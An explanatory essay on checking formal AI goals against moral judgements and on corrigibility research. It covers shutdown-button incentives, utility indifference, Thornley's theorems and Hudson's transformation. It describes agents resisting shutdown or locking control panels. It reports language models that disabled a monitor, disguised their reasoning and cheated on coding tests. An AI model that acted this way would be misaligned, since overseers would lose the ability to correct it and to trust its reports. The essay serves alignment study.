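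When a principle conflicts with an intuition, people sometimes keep the principle and revise the intuition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of rationing medical care by age, which many people at first consider as bad as rationing by race. But people age and do not change race, so a rule that treats ages differently can still treat everyone equally over a lifetime. Someone who notices this may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable. Similarly, a formal goal may be right even if it conflicts with an intuition.

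Rawls distinguished a narrow equilibrium, which only tidies up a person's existing views, from a wide one, which also takes in rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that these theories should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements the principle was meant to fit. So if a designer chose a formal goal because it seems to favour art and science, the fact that it favours them is no further evidence for it.

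Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model of reflective equilibrium in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* and found almost no earlier attempts. Two careful people can still apply the method differently.

### Turning the method into a test

A designer can test a formal goal in three steps:

1. Find what the goal ranks highest among everything a powerful agent could bring about, not just what it rewards in familiar cases.
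2. Compare that outcome with considered judgements.
3. If they conflict, decide whether to reject the goal or revise the judgement.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not settle how they apply, so somebody has to interpret them in each case. A precise mathematical goal leaves no room for interpretation. People can therefore find out exactly what they would be agreeing to and compare it with what they value, but nobody can soften the result later by interpreting the goal sensibly.

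The third step depends on how good the conditions were when people made the judgement, how many other judgements they would have to abandon along with it, and whether the goal has any independent support. It also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A philosopher who accepts a principle with an unpleasant consequence can change their mind later. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an imaginary "Golem Genie" that asks for a set of moral principles and then enforces them literally throughout the universe forever. Giving a goal to a very powerful agent could be just as irreversible, so a designer needs much stronger grounds than a philosopher does to overrule a firm judgement.

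### Why people miss what a goal ranks highest

The first step is the one that people most often get wrong. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the usual mistake. Let U be the proposed goal and V what the designer really values. The designer considers a few policies and finds that one of them, π₁, scores highest on U and is also good according to V. The agent searches a larger set of policies and finds π₀, for which

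E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], but E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

Yudkowsky's molecular smileys are an unforeseen maximum of this kind, and so is the encrypted data that an agent might feed itself to make compression progress.

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies a goal as stated but defeats its purpose. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. As in the railway example, good results from a less capable AI are weak evidence about which outcome ranks highest under its goal.

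Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes an AI that freezes people's faces into smiles. If the designers forbid interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Danaher also mentions critics who think that predicting such literal behaviour means assuming a particular style of AI. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone will build such an agent, but that doesn't change which outcomes rank highest under the goal.

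Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons why people overlook these options. One is that people search for solutions they would like, so someone trying to open a stuck jar does not think of dynamite. Chess players can look for moves they would hate their opponent to make, but they have to deliberately take the opponent's perspective, and few people have practice doing this for an agent that wants only smiles. Another reason is that the best options may break patterns that hold in ordinary life, where hardly any problem has a solution made of tiny molecular objects.

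People may also confuse a policy that helps achieve a goal with the policy that achieves it best. Making people happy produces more smiles than doing nothing, but a smile maximiser would do it only if no other policy produced even more. Arbital offers no experiments to support these explanations, although proposals like Hibbard's suggest that people do make the mistake.

A designer can search more systematically by listing what the formula leaves out. The goal of producing smiles leaves unspecified their size, their material, and whether a person is smiling. An AI pursuing that goal can push each of these to whatever extreme yields the most smiles, much as the attributes missing from a proxy fall to their minimum in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

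### A worked case: maximising pleasure

A goal of maximising total pleasure seems humane in familiar cases, because it favours curing painful diseases and giving people enough to eat.

To find what a goal of maximizing total pleasure ranks highest, we can compare how much pleasure different lives produce with the same resources. Suppose a flourishing human life produces 5 units of pleasure a day and uses 100 units of resources, while an isolated brain with its pleasure centres permanently stimulated produces 10 units of pleasure a day and uses 1 unit of resources. The resources for 1,000 flourishing lives would support 100,000 brains. The lives would produce 5,000 units of pleasure a day and the brains 1,000,000. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a powerful agent with this goal to go further and fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating a single moment of intense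 pleasure.

Restricting the goal to human pleasure does not help much. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, the brain adds a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. An agent could therefore meet the goal by altering people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels wonderful.

The second step is to compare this with people's considered judgements. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. While floating in a tank, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

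A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can reply that the refusal to plug in is not a considered judgement. Some people may doubt that the machine would work, and others may prefer the life they know. We can test for the second motive by reversing the case and asking whether you would leave the machine if you learned that it was producing your present life and that your real life would be less pleasant. If you would stay, attachment to a familiar life probably explains much of your refusal to plug in.

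This reply has some force, but it defends only a person's choice to enter the machine. The outcome that the goal ranks highest also replaces everyone alive, without their consent, with minds that have no friends, projects or knowledge. Accepting that outcome would mean giving up firm judgements about killing, consent, friendship and truth. The main support for the goal is that pleasure matters, which is equally compatible with other things mattering too, so we should keep those judgements and reject the goal. Rejecting it doesn't imply that pleasure is bad. Arbital uses the term "apple pie problem" for defending a good thing so loyally that one treats it as the only good thing.

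Replacing pleasure with another simple quantity often leads to similar problems. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an agent could minimise suffering by painlessly killing everyone, or maximise the satisfaction of desires by rewiring people to want only what is easy to provide.

### Is human value too complex for a simple goal?

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people value for their own sake, including pleasure, life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement and novelty. Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses the list to introduce an argument, associated with Yudkowsky, that no simple goal will lead a powerful AI to good outcomes unless it refers back to people. The argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, since otherwise an intelligent agent might find its own way to good values. It also depends on three other premises.

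The first premise is that human value consists of many independent facts. For example, happiness does not seem to explain everything people value about freedom. A little more freedom often makes people happier, so freedom may seem valuable only as a means to happiness. But a powerful happiness maximiser would have better ways to increase happiness that involve no freedom, such as the stimulated brains, and most people would object to them.

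Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence from psychology. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked men which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This shows that people are bad at reporting their own reasons and would struggle to write down their values. But it is weak evidence that human values are complex, because people could be equally bad at reporting a simple value.

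The second premise is that no short formula generates all these facts. Arbital's argument for it is that most long strings of data cannot be compressed. A random file of 1,000 bytes has less than one chance in a billion billion of being compressible by even 10 bytes. But human values are not random, since they came from evolution and culture. The same reasoning would have led us to expect that no short equations could describe the motions of the planets. Better evidence for the premise is that actual proposals, such as reducing all value to pleasure, have repeatedly failed.

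The third premise is that value is fragile, so a definition that omits a small part of it can lose nearly everything. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly. He also imagines aliens who share most human values but get bored much less easily, and who spend most of their computing power replaying a single wonderful experience. The phone number comparison is misleading because a wrong number is useless however close it is. Neth's examples show that the loss from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall and how much it matters.

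One of the best replies to the argument comes from Muehlhauser and Helm themselves, who suggest that reflection might simplify people's values by removing accidents of evolution and culture. For example, someone who could choose their own desires might not keep a craving for ice cream. Perhaps only a short list of values, or even a single principle, would remain.

Nobody can currently rule out that some unknown simple goal would eventually win everyone over. But as a comment on the Arbital article points out, people are not confident enough in any simple goal to commit to it irrevocably. A designer choosing a goal today therefore gains little from the possibility that such a goal exists.

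Another reply is that a short formula can refer to something complex. "Whatever this person would want after a year of reflection" is brief, but the answer depends on everything in the person's mind. Arbital excludes such indirect goals from the argument. One such goal is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. A trained network can also store far more detail about human values than anyone could write by hand, but Arbital cautions that a complicated learned goal can have an unforeseen maximum too.

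The argument therefore gives good reason to be suspicious of direct goals that fit on one line, such as compression progress, but we still have to find out what ranks highest under each one.

### Can a single number represent what people value?

A longer formula might still have the wrong form. *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), by the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala, proposes eight criteria for a model of one person's values. The most important is that the model should be useful for AI safety engineering. It should also be psychologically realistic, make testable predictions, explain how values affect behaviour, and fit existing theories in fields such as neuroscience. The last three criteria are that it should represent inner conflicts, allow values to change, and extend old values to new situations.

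Sotala illustrates the last of these with American property law, which once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, the law limited this control to a certain height. The change took little from landowners and made air travel possible, but a model could reach this compromise only if it represented why people care about owning land.

Sotala then applied the list to a proposal by Sezener (2015), which treats a person as an agent maximising rewards and looks for the program most likely to generate those rewards. The proposal does well on usefulness because it gives an equation, though an uncomputable one, for the probability of each candidate program. But it is too general to test and has no obvious way to represent a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. It also treats the reward program as fixed, although people's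 values change.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends this criticism to most alignment research, which it calls preferentist. Preferentists model people as roughly maximising a utility function and try to build AI systems that maximise the same function, or a combined one when there are several people. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while making a choice, and that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

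Suppose someone has to choose between careers in music and law and thinks that neither is better. If both had the same utility, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter. Yet many people would remain just as torn. They clearly prefer the higher salary to the lower one, so no assignment of single numbers fits all three judgements:

U(music) = U(law) and U(law with a raise) > U(law), so U(law with a raise) > U(music).

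Two scores per career can represent this. Suppose music scores 8 for creativity and 4 for income, while law scores 4 for creativity and 8 for income. Suppose also that one option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. A raise that lifts law's income score to 9 then makes law better than it was, but still not better than music. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs, such as music and law, unranked.

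A defender of utility functions can reply that a machine has to do something, and that a single number makes its choices consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every option. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. For broader systems, they would replace preferences with standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on them.

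This is a strong objection to treating any utility function as a complete account of someone's values. It is a weaker objection to formal goals in general, because a formal goal can use a partial order instead of a utility function, and it might rank outcomes well enough for a limited purpose without describing anyone's psychology.

### Firm judgements that conflict

Even a perfect method for collecting considered judgements would face a further problem, because some of the firmest ones contradict each other. Philosophers have proved several theorems to this effect in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a simple one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses four conditions:

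- **Quality:** some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any well-off group, there is some larger, worse-off group such that spreading welfare equally across both, at any level in between, is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
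- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

Suppose that 1,000 people at a welfare level of 100 satisfy the quality condition, that levels up to 3 count as very low, and that a million is a large enough group for inequality aversion.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 people at 100 | | |
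| B: the same 1,000 at 101, plus 1 million at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
| C: 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| D: 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |
| A again | At least as good | Quality |

The first three comparisons make D better than A, but the last makes A at least as good as D, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four. A goal that maximises total welfare violates quality, because D's total is about 3 million and A's is 100,000. A goal that maximises average welfare violates dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to about 1.1 in B.

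Eckersley argues that learning the goal from people would not help, because their judgements contain the same conflict. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, for instance that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a high-stakes system while people disagree so much, and proposes making the goal uncertain instead.

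One way is to use a partial order. At least two of the four comparisons must then be left undecided, because any three determine the fourth. Another is to give each comparison a probability of being correct. In any complete ranking at least one of the four is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/4 or more. An uncertain agent still needs a rule for acting, such as asking people, doing nothing or choosing at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

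The conflict is between the judgements themselves, so a committee with no formula would face it too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every formal goal is unacceptable. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise one of the four conditions, so a goal shouldn't be rejected only because it violates one. But the designers of a goal that compares populations should state which condition it violates and why they accept that.

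### Whose judgements count, and how reliable are they?

Rawls first presented reflective equilibrium as a method for one person, but a powerful agent's goal would affect everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to extend the method to more people. People with different moral outlooks can each reach their own equilibrium and look for principles they all accept. Researchers can also use surveys and interviews. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, revised their theory of social disadvantage after talking to disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. Others would collect only the public's judgements about cases, since many people have no general moral theory.

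These methods may not produce agreement. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) reports the usual reply, which is that people can compare rival equilibria by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, as they do with rival scientific theories. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, not to identify the true morality.

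Disagreement about values matters less when rejecting a goal than when choosing one. Utilitarians, Christians and libertarians may never agree on the best future, but nearly all of them would reject a universe of tiny minds repeating one pleasant moment. If people with such different values would reject a goal, we can rule it out without settling whose judgements are best.

A more radical worry is that the judgements are unreliable whoever makes them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that their belief came from such a pill no longer has a reason to hold it, though it might still be true. According to debunking arguments, natural selection affected our values in a similar way, by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce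 rather than what is morally true.

Some of these arguments target particular judgements. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill several others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that people judge the cases differently because of an emotional response to close physical violence, which our ancestors often faced, and that this response has no moral importance. A designer who finds this convincing can give the footbridge judgement less weight, and Singer's view then becomes one of the background theories in a wide equilibrium.

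Other debunking arguments target all moral judgements. Dale and Saad note that if such an argument succeeded completely, people could not even make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. It would not help someone defend a formal goal against an intuition, because it would equally undermine the reasons for choosing that goal. The hedonist faces a milder version of this problem, because evolution may explain why people like pleasure just as well as it explains why they want real friends and achievements.

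In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Anyone testing a goal should therefore present its highest-ranked outcome in several ways and to different people, and give most weight to judgements that stay the same.

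## Would an agent with this goal let itself be corrected?

Even a carefully tested goal may need changing once an agent is pursuing it. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons: the designers may have specified the goal wrongly, the agent may have learned something other than what they specified, or people may now want something different. In each case, the correction works only if the agent accepts it.

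### What a corrigible agent should do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term "corrigible". They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to make others press it.
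4. Any agents it builds, and any later versions of itself, also shut down on request.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement matters because an agent that wants to shut down is of little use, and might misbehave to get people to press the button. Corrigibility in the broader sense also requires an agent not to deceive its programmers and to repair broken safety measures.

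An ordinary maximiser fails the second requirement. Suppose the owners of the floor-cleaning robot want to change its goal to watering plants. Its present goal assigns 10 to a future of clean floors and 2 to a future spent watering plants. If the robot does nothing, the change goes ahead with probability 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If it spends the first hour locking its control panel, it gets no utility in that hour but is then free to clean, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it locks the panel. The robot would be just as committed to watering plants after the change, but that doesn't affect its choice, because it scores both futures by its present goal.

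Shutdown is an extreme case, worth 0 to the robot. The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but it will still lock the panel if the reward is too small, and it will press the button itself if the reward is more than 10. The value of carrying on varies from day to day, so a fixed reward is unlikely to stay in the narrow range that avoids both.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considered making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

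Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the general method as joining two utility functions with a switch. Let U_N be the normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. A standard version is:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed] if somebody does

The extra terms compensate the agent for what it would otherwise lose. For the floor robot, carrying on is worth 10, and shutting down is worth 0 plus 10 in compensation. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10 no matter how likely people are to press it, while locking the panel is worth only 9.

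Unfortunately, the same arithmetic gives the robot no reason to look after the button. If a wire comes loose and takes an hour to repair, repairing it is worth 9 and ignoring it is worth 10. If a helper robot is cheaper to build without a button, the robot will build it without one. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, adds that such an agent has no incentive to make sure it receives the correct instructions.

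The formula can also reward an agent for arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose a pipe leaks on half of all days, and carrying on is worth 2 on leaky days and 10 on dry days. If button presses are unrelated to the leaks, the robot's expected utility is 6. But the robot could rig the button so that a leak presses it. The button then stays unpressed only on dry days, so the compensation and the robot's expected utility both rise to 10.

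We can remove this incentive by giving the robot the score it would have earned on that particular day if nobody had pressed the button. The robot then expects a score of 6 whether or not it rigs the button. But it chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown, for example by moving out of a doorway.

*New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by Soares and colleagues, reported that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all the requirements.

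### Why most useful agents care about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that the difficulty extends beyond expected-utility maximisers. The first theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which an agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These options change only the chance that someone presses the button, not what happens afterwards in either case. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

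- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It does not care whether it tampered with the button, except for the effects.
- It does not mind how probability is divided between outcomes it considers equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
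- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens when someone presses it.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer whenever two possible lives are equally long. If it considers a short life with three facts exactly as good as a long life with two, adding one fact to either life will make the agent prefer that life. With zero to five facts in each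 life, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

Tampering usually requires a sacrifice, but the third theorem shows that this will not always deter a patient agent. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up 50 to avoid being switched off before it can discover the 101. This assumes that the agent is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after a step in which it discovers nothing. The trade-off is serious because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

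The third assumption is the most natural one to give up. This would mean training agents to dislike tampering, which Thornley doubts would be reliable. An agent can interfere with the button by hiding its behaviour, misleading people, making a decoy button or creating copies that ignore the real one. Training against these methods one at a time might teach the agent to avoid only those methods. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

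### No preference between lives of different lengths

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives up completeness instead. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. This resembles the partial order between careers in music and law, except that no improvement to one life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a life of another length. By Thornley's definition, an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

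It might seem that such an agent would also choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. But a real action rarely guarantees a life of a particular length, and usually leaves some chance of each. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips has these options:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
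| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each length of life, and finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either length. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip and only change the odds of a longer life, and the agent does not value that change. Thornley compares this to someone who likes all the flavours in an ice cream shop equally and spins a wheel to choose one, and who would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

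Sometimes neither option is better at every length. Thornley shows that, with further assumptions, the agent then adds up its utilities for the possible lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option earns $1 at either length, for a total of 2, and the second earns $0 or $3, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses the second option, which is sensible if it will probably keep running.

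Hudson objects that the agent makes the same choice even when shutdown is almost certain. If it has only a 1% chance of running at the next step, investing earns an average of 3 cents instead of a dollar. Hudson argues that this lowers performance and falls short of corrigibility, because the agent acts as if it were sure to survive a shutdown command when it almost certainly won't.

Thornley discusses two other exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient place. Designers can reduce this risk by providing several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence that it is powerful enough to make more paperclips later. If it expects 10 paperclips in the longer life after resisting, the totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so it resists.

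Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer feeble resistance, which might raise its chance of survival from 10% to only 10.01%. This is plausible, but the theorems do not guarantee that the agent will interpret the evidence this way.

### Putting safety terms first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers environments with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which it gets no further reward. It can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single stream of rewards can make an agent meet all five requirements in every such environment. An agent that maximises its total reward will avoid shutdown whenever it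 expects to get more by carrying on, and it has a strong incentive to rewire its reward.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition of these environments includes flaws in the reward. The result does not rule out a single reward that works in a particular environment without those flaws.

Nayebi's remedy is five separate reward terms, ranked in strict priority. The first term rewards the agent for waiting for human approval instead of acting or switching itself off unasked. The others, in order, reward it for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

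*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) analyses objectives with strict priorities, called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order. The agent compares options by their first score and uses the second only to break ties. For example, an agent that puts safety first will choose a 9.9% risk of an accident with no reward over a 10% risk with a reward of a million. No ordinary utility function can represent this preference, because it would have to make an accident infinitely worse than any loss of reward. But most actions slightly change the risk of an accident, so such an agent might rarely take its task into account.

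Nayebi uses large differences in weight to get a similar effect. Suppose the five weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score is always between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which takes 20 points off the total. Even if it also raised the scores for truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task as much as possible, the agent would gain only 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so it waits for approval. A weighted sum is still a single number, so the protection comes from what the terms reward and how far apart the weights are, not from having several streams.

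These scores will contain errors if the agent has to learn them. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. If the mildest irreversible action incurs half the maximum penalty, the weights above give C = 3.2. With both errors at 0.01 points, the probability of a failure is at most 16%.

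The guarantee for repeated rounds is much weaker. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. The margin against irreversible actions is always less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward in the next round would then count for less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. Larger gaps between the weights would not raise this limit, because they also increase M. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure includes a factor of 111 for three rounds and 11,111 for five.

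Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. An agent that always asks permission, tells the truth and obeys can still do harm if its overseer approves a harmful action, and an agent that disables its off switch might go on to do a great deal of good. In the single-round case, Nayebi's agent benefits people on average if shutdown is harmless and the overseer turns the agent off whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown. So corrigibility can't replace a goal that fits people's considered judgements, but it gives people a chance to correct a goal that doesn't.

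### Making an existing goal corrigible

Hudson's method turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself. In the example, an agent's goal is to reach a target in a gridworld, a simple environment made of square tiles. To get there, it has to cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request. The agent can also detour to press a button that disables these requests.

Suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, that making the detour first reduces this to 8, and that the tile requests shutdown half the time. If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses. If the designers forbid refusal, the direct route is worth only 5, so the agent presses the button first. If they offer a large reward for accepting shutdown, it keeps returning to the tile until it receives a request. Hudson's transformation avoids all three problems:

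1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost.
2. Score each action by what the original goal would expect if the agent refused all updates.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. Make the agent maximise this score one step at a time, without counting the scores of later steps.

With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are as follows:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
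| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent's best plan is now to go directly to the target and accept any request to shut down. Because it can refuse updates without penalty, it has no reason to avoid them in ways that take more effort. The second step then removes the advantage of refusing, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better.

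The agent has to maximise one step at a time because otherwise it would have a reason to keep its goal, to earn more of these scores later. It can still plan ahead, because each score already includes a forecast of the long-term results. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot use the action to tamper with that reward.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no intrinsic value on its own preservation. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. That assumption could fail if people treat a corrigible agent differently, although Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more.

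The method covers only updates sent through channels that the designers have chosen. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates without leaving it worse off, so designers have to make sure that interference leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that are not corrigible, but it needs a list of the actions that would do this, and Hudson does not give a complete list.

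The transformation also shares a weakness with utility indifference. The agent scores its actions as if it will refuse every update, so it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown it will in fact accept. Hudson suggests that the original goal could lead the agent to make shutdown harmless. It is hard to see how it could, because the forecasts leave out shutdowns the agent could have refused.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to disable an unauthorised source of shutdown requests but leave the authorised one working. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended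 behaviour. Agents given large rewards for accepting updates did almost as well overall, but they often ignored nearby ripe fruit to reach supervised fruit and receive the update.

A third experiment gave three language models coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them the transformed version of the goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, which illustrates Nayebi's point that a corrigible agent doesn't necessarily behave well. None of the prompts simply asked the models to accept shutdown, so we can't tell how much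 of the improvement came from the details of the transformation.

### Corrigibility as the whole goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms suggest a more radical approach: making corrigibility an agent's only goal instead of adding it to another one. Such an agent might look for a cure for a disease, but only because its principal (the person or group it serves) wanted one. It would treat itself as a tool that may have flaws and help its principal find and fix them.

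One proposed training method rewards agents according to a formal measure of corrigibility. The agents would practise with simulated principals, and their successful attempts would become training data for language models. Developers could also use human feedback on how well a model defers to people and empowers them, or written principles devoted entirely to corrigibility. Red teams would try to provoke bad behaviour to find remaining failures.

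The main attraction of making corrigibility the goal is that small errors might be easier to correct. An agent with a different, slightly wrong goal has a reason to protect the error, but a nearly corrigible agent may help people remove it. However, a formal measure of corrigibility is a proxy, and a powerful optimiser might satisfy it in unwanted ways. For example, an agent rewarded for helping people correct its flaws could introduce new flaws for them to correct.

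The proposal also depends heavily on the principal. Hudson warns that people who control a corrigible agent's update channel could replace a socially beneficial goal with one that serves their private interests, and the agent would let them.

### Is the problem as hard as it looks?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that, without substantial further assumptions about what agents want and believe, these arguments don't show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

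Self-preservation helps an agent achieve many individual goals. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and these might outweigh self-preservation. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, which gives the agent another reason to stop.

Thorstad similarly criticizes Thornley's first theorem for not representing people asking the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it found in the street but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but change its mind when people ask it to stop. The request could be evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, where an agent is unsure what a human wants. An agent that respects people's wishes might also object to tampering with a button after such a request, and this objection would violate Thornley's third assumption.

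Experimenters have found that some current language models avoid shutdown in artificial tests, but that clearer instructions often reduce or remove the behaviour. This is a good reason not to conclude that every advanced AI system will resist shutdown.

But the criticism does little to help many proposed formal goals, because we know what a written goal contains. A goal of calculating digits of pi has no term for respecting people's wishes, and a request to stop calculating is not evidence that stopping will produce more digits. If a proposal relies on the agent learning from such requests or wanting to respect them, the goal has to give the agent a reason to do so. Corrigibility also has to cover ordinary mistakes, since people may want to correct a goal long before it threatens a catastrophe.

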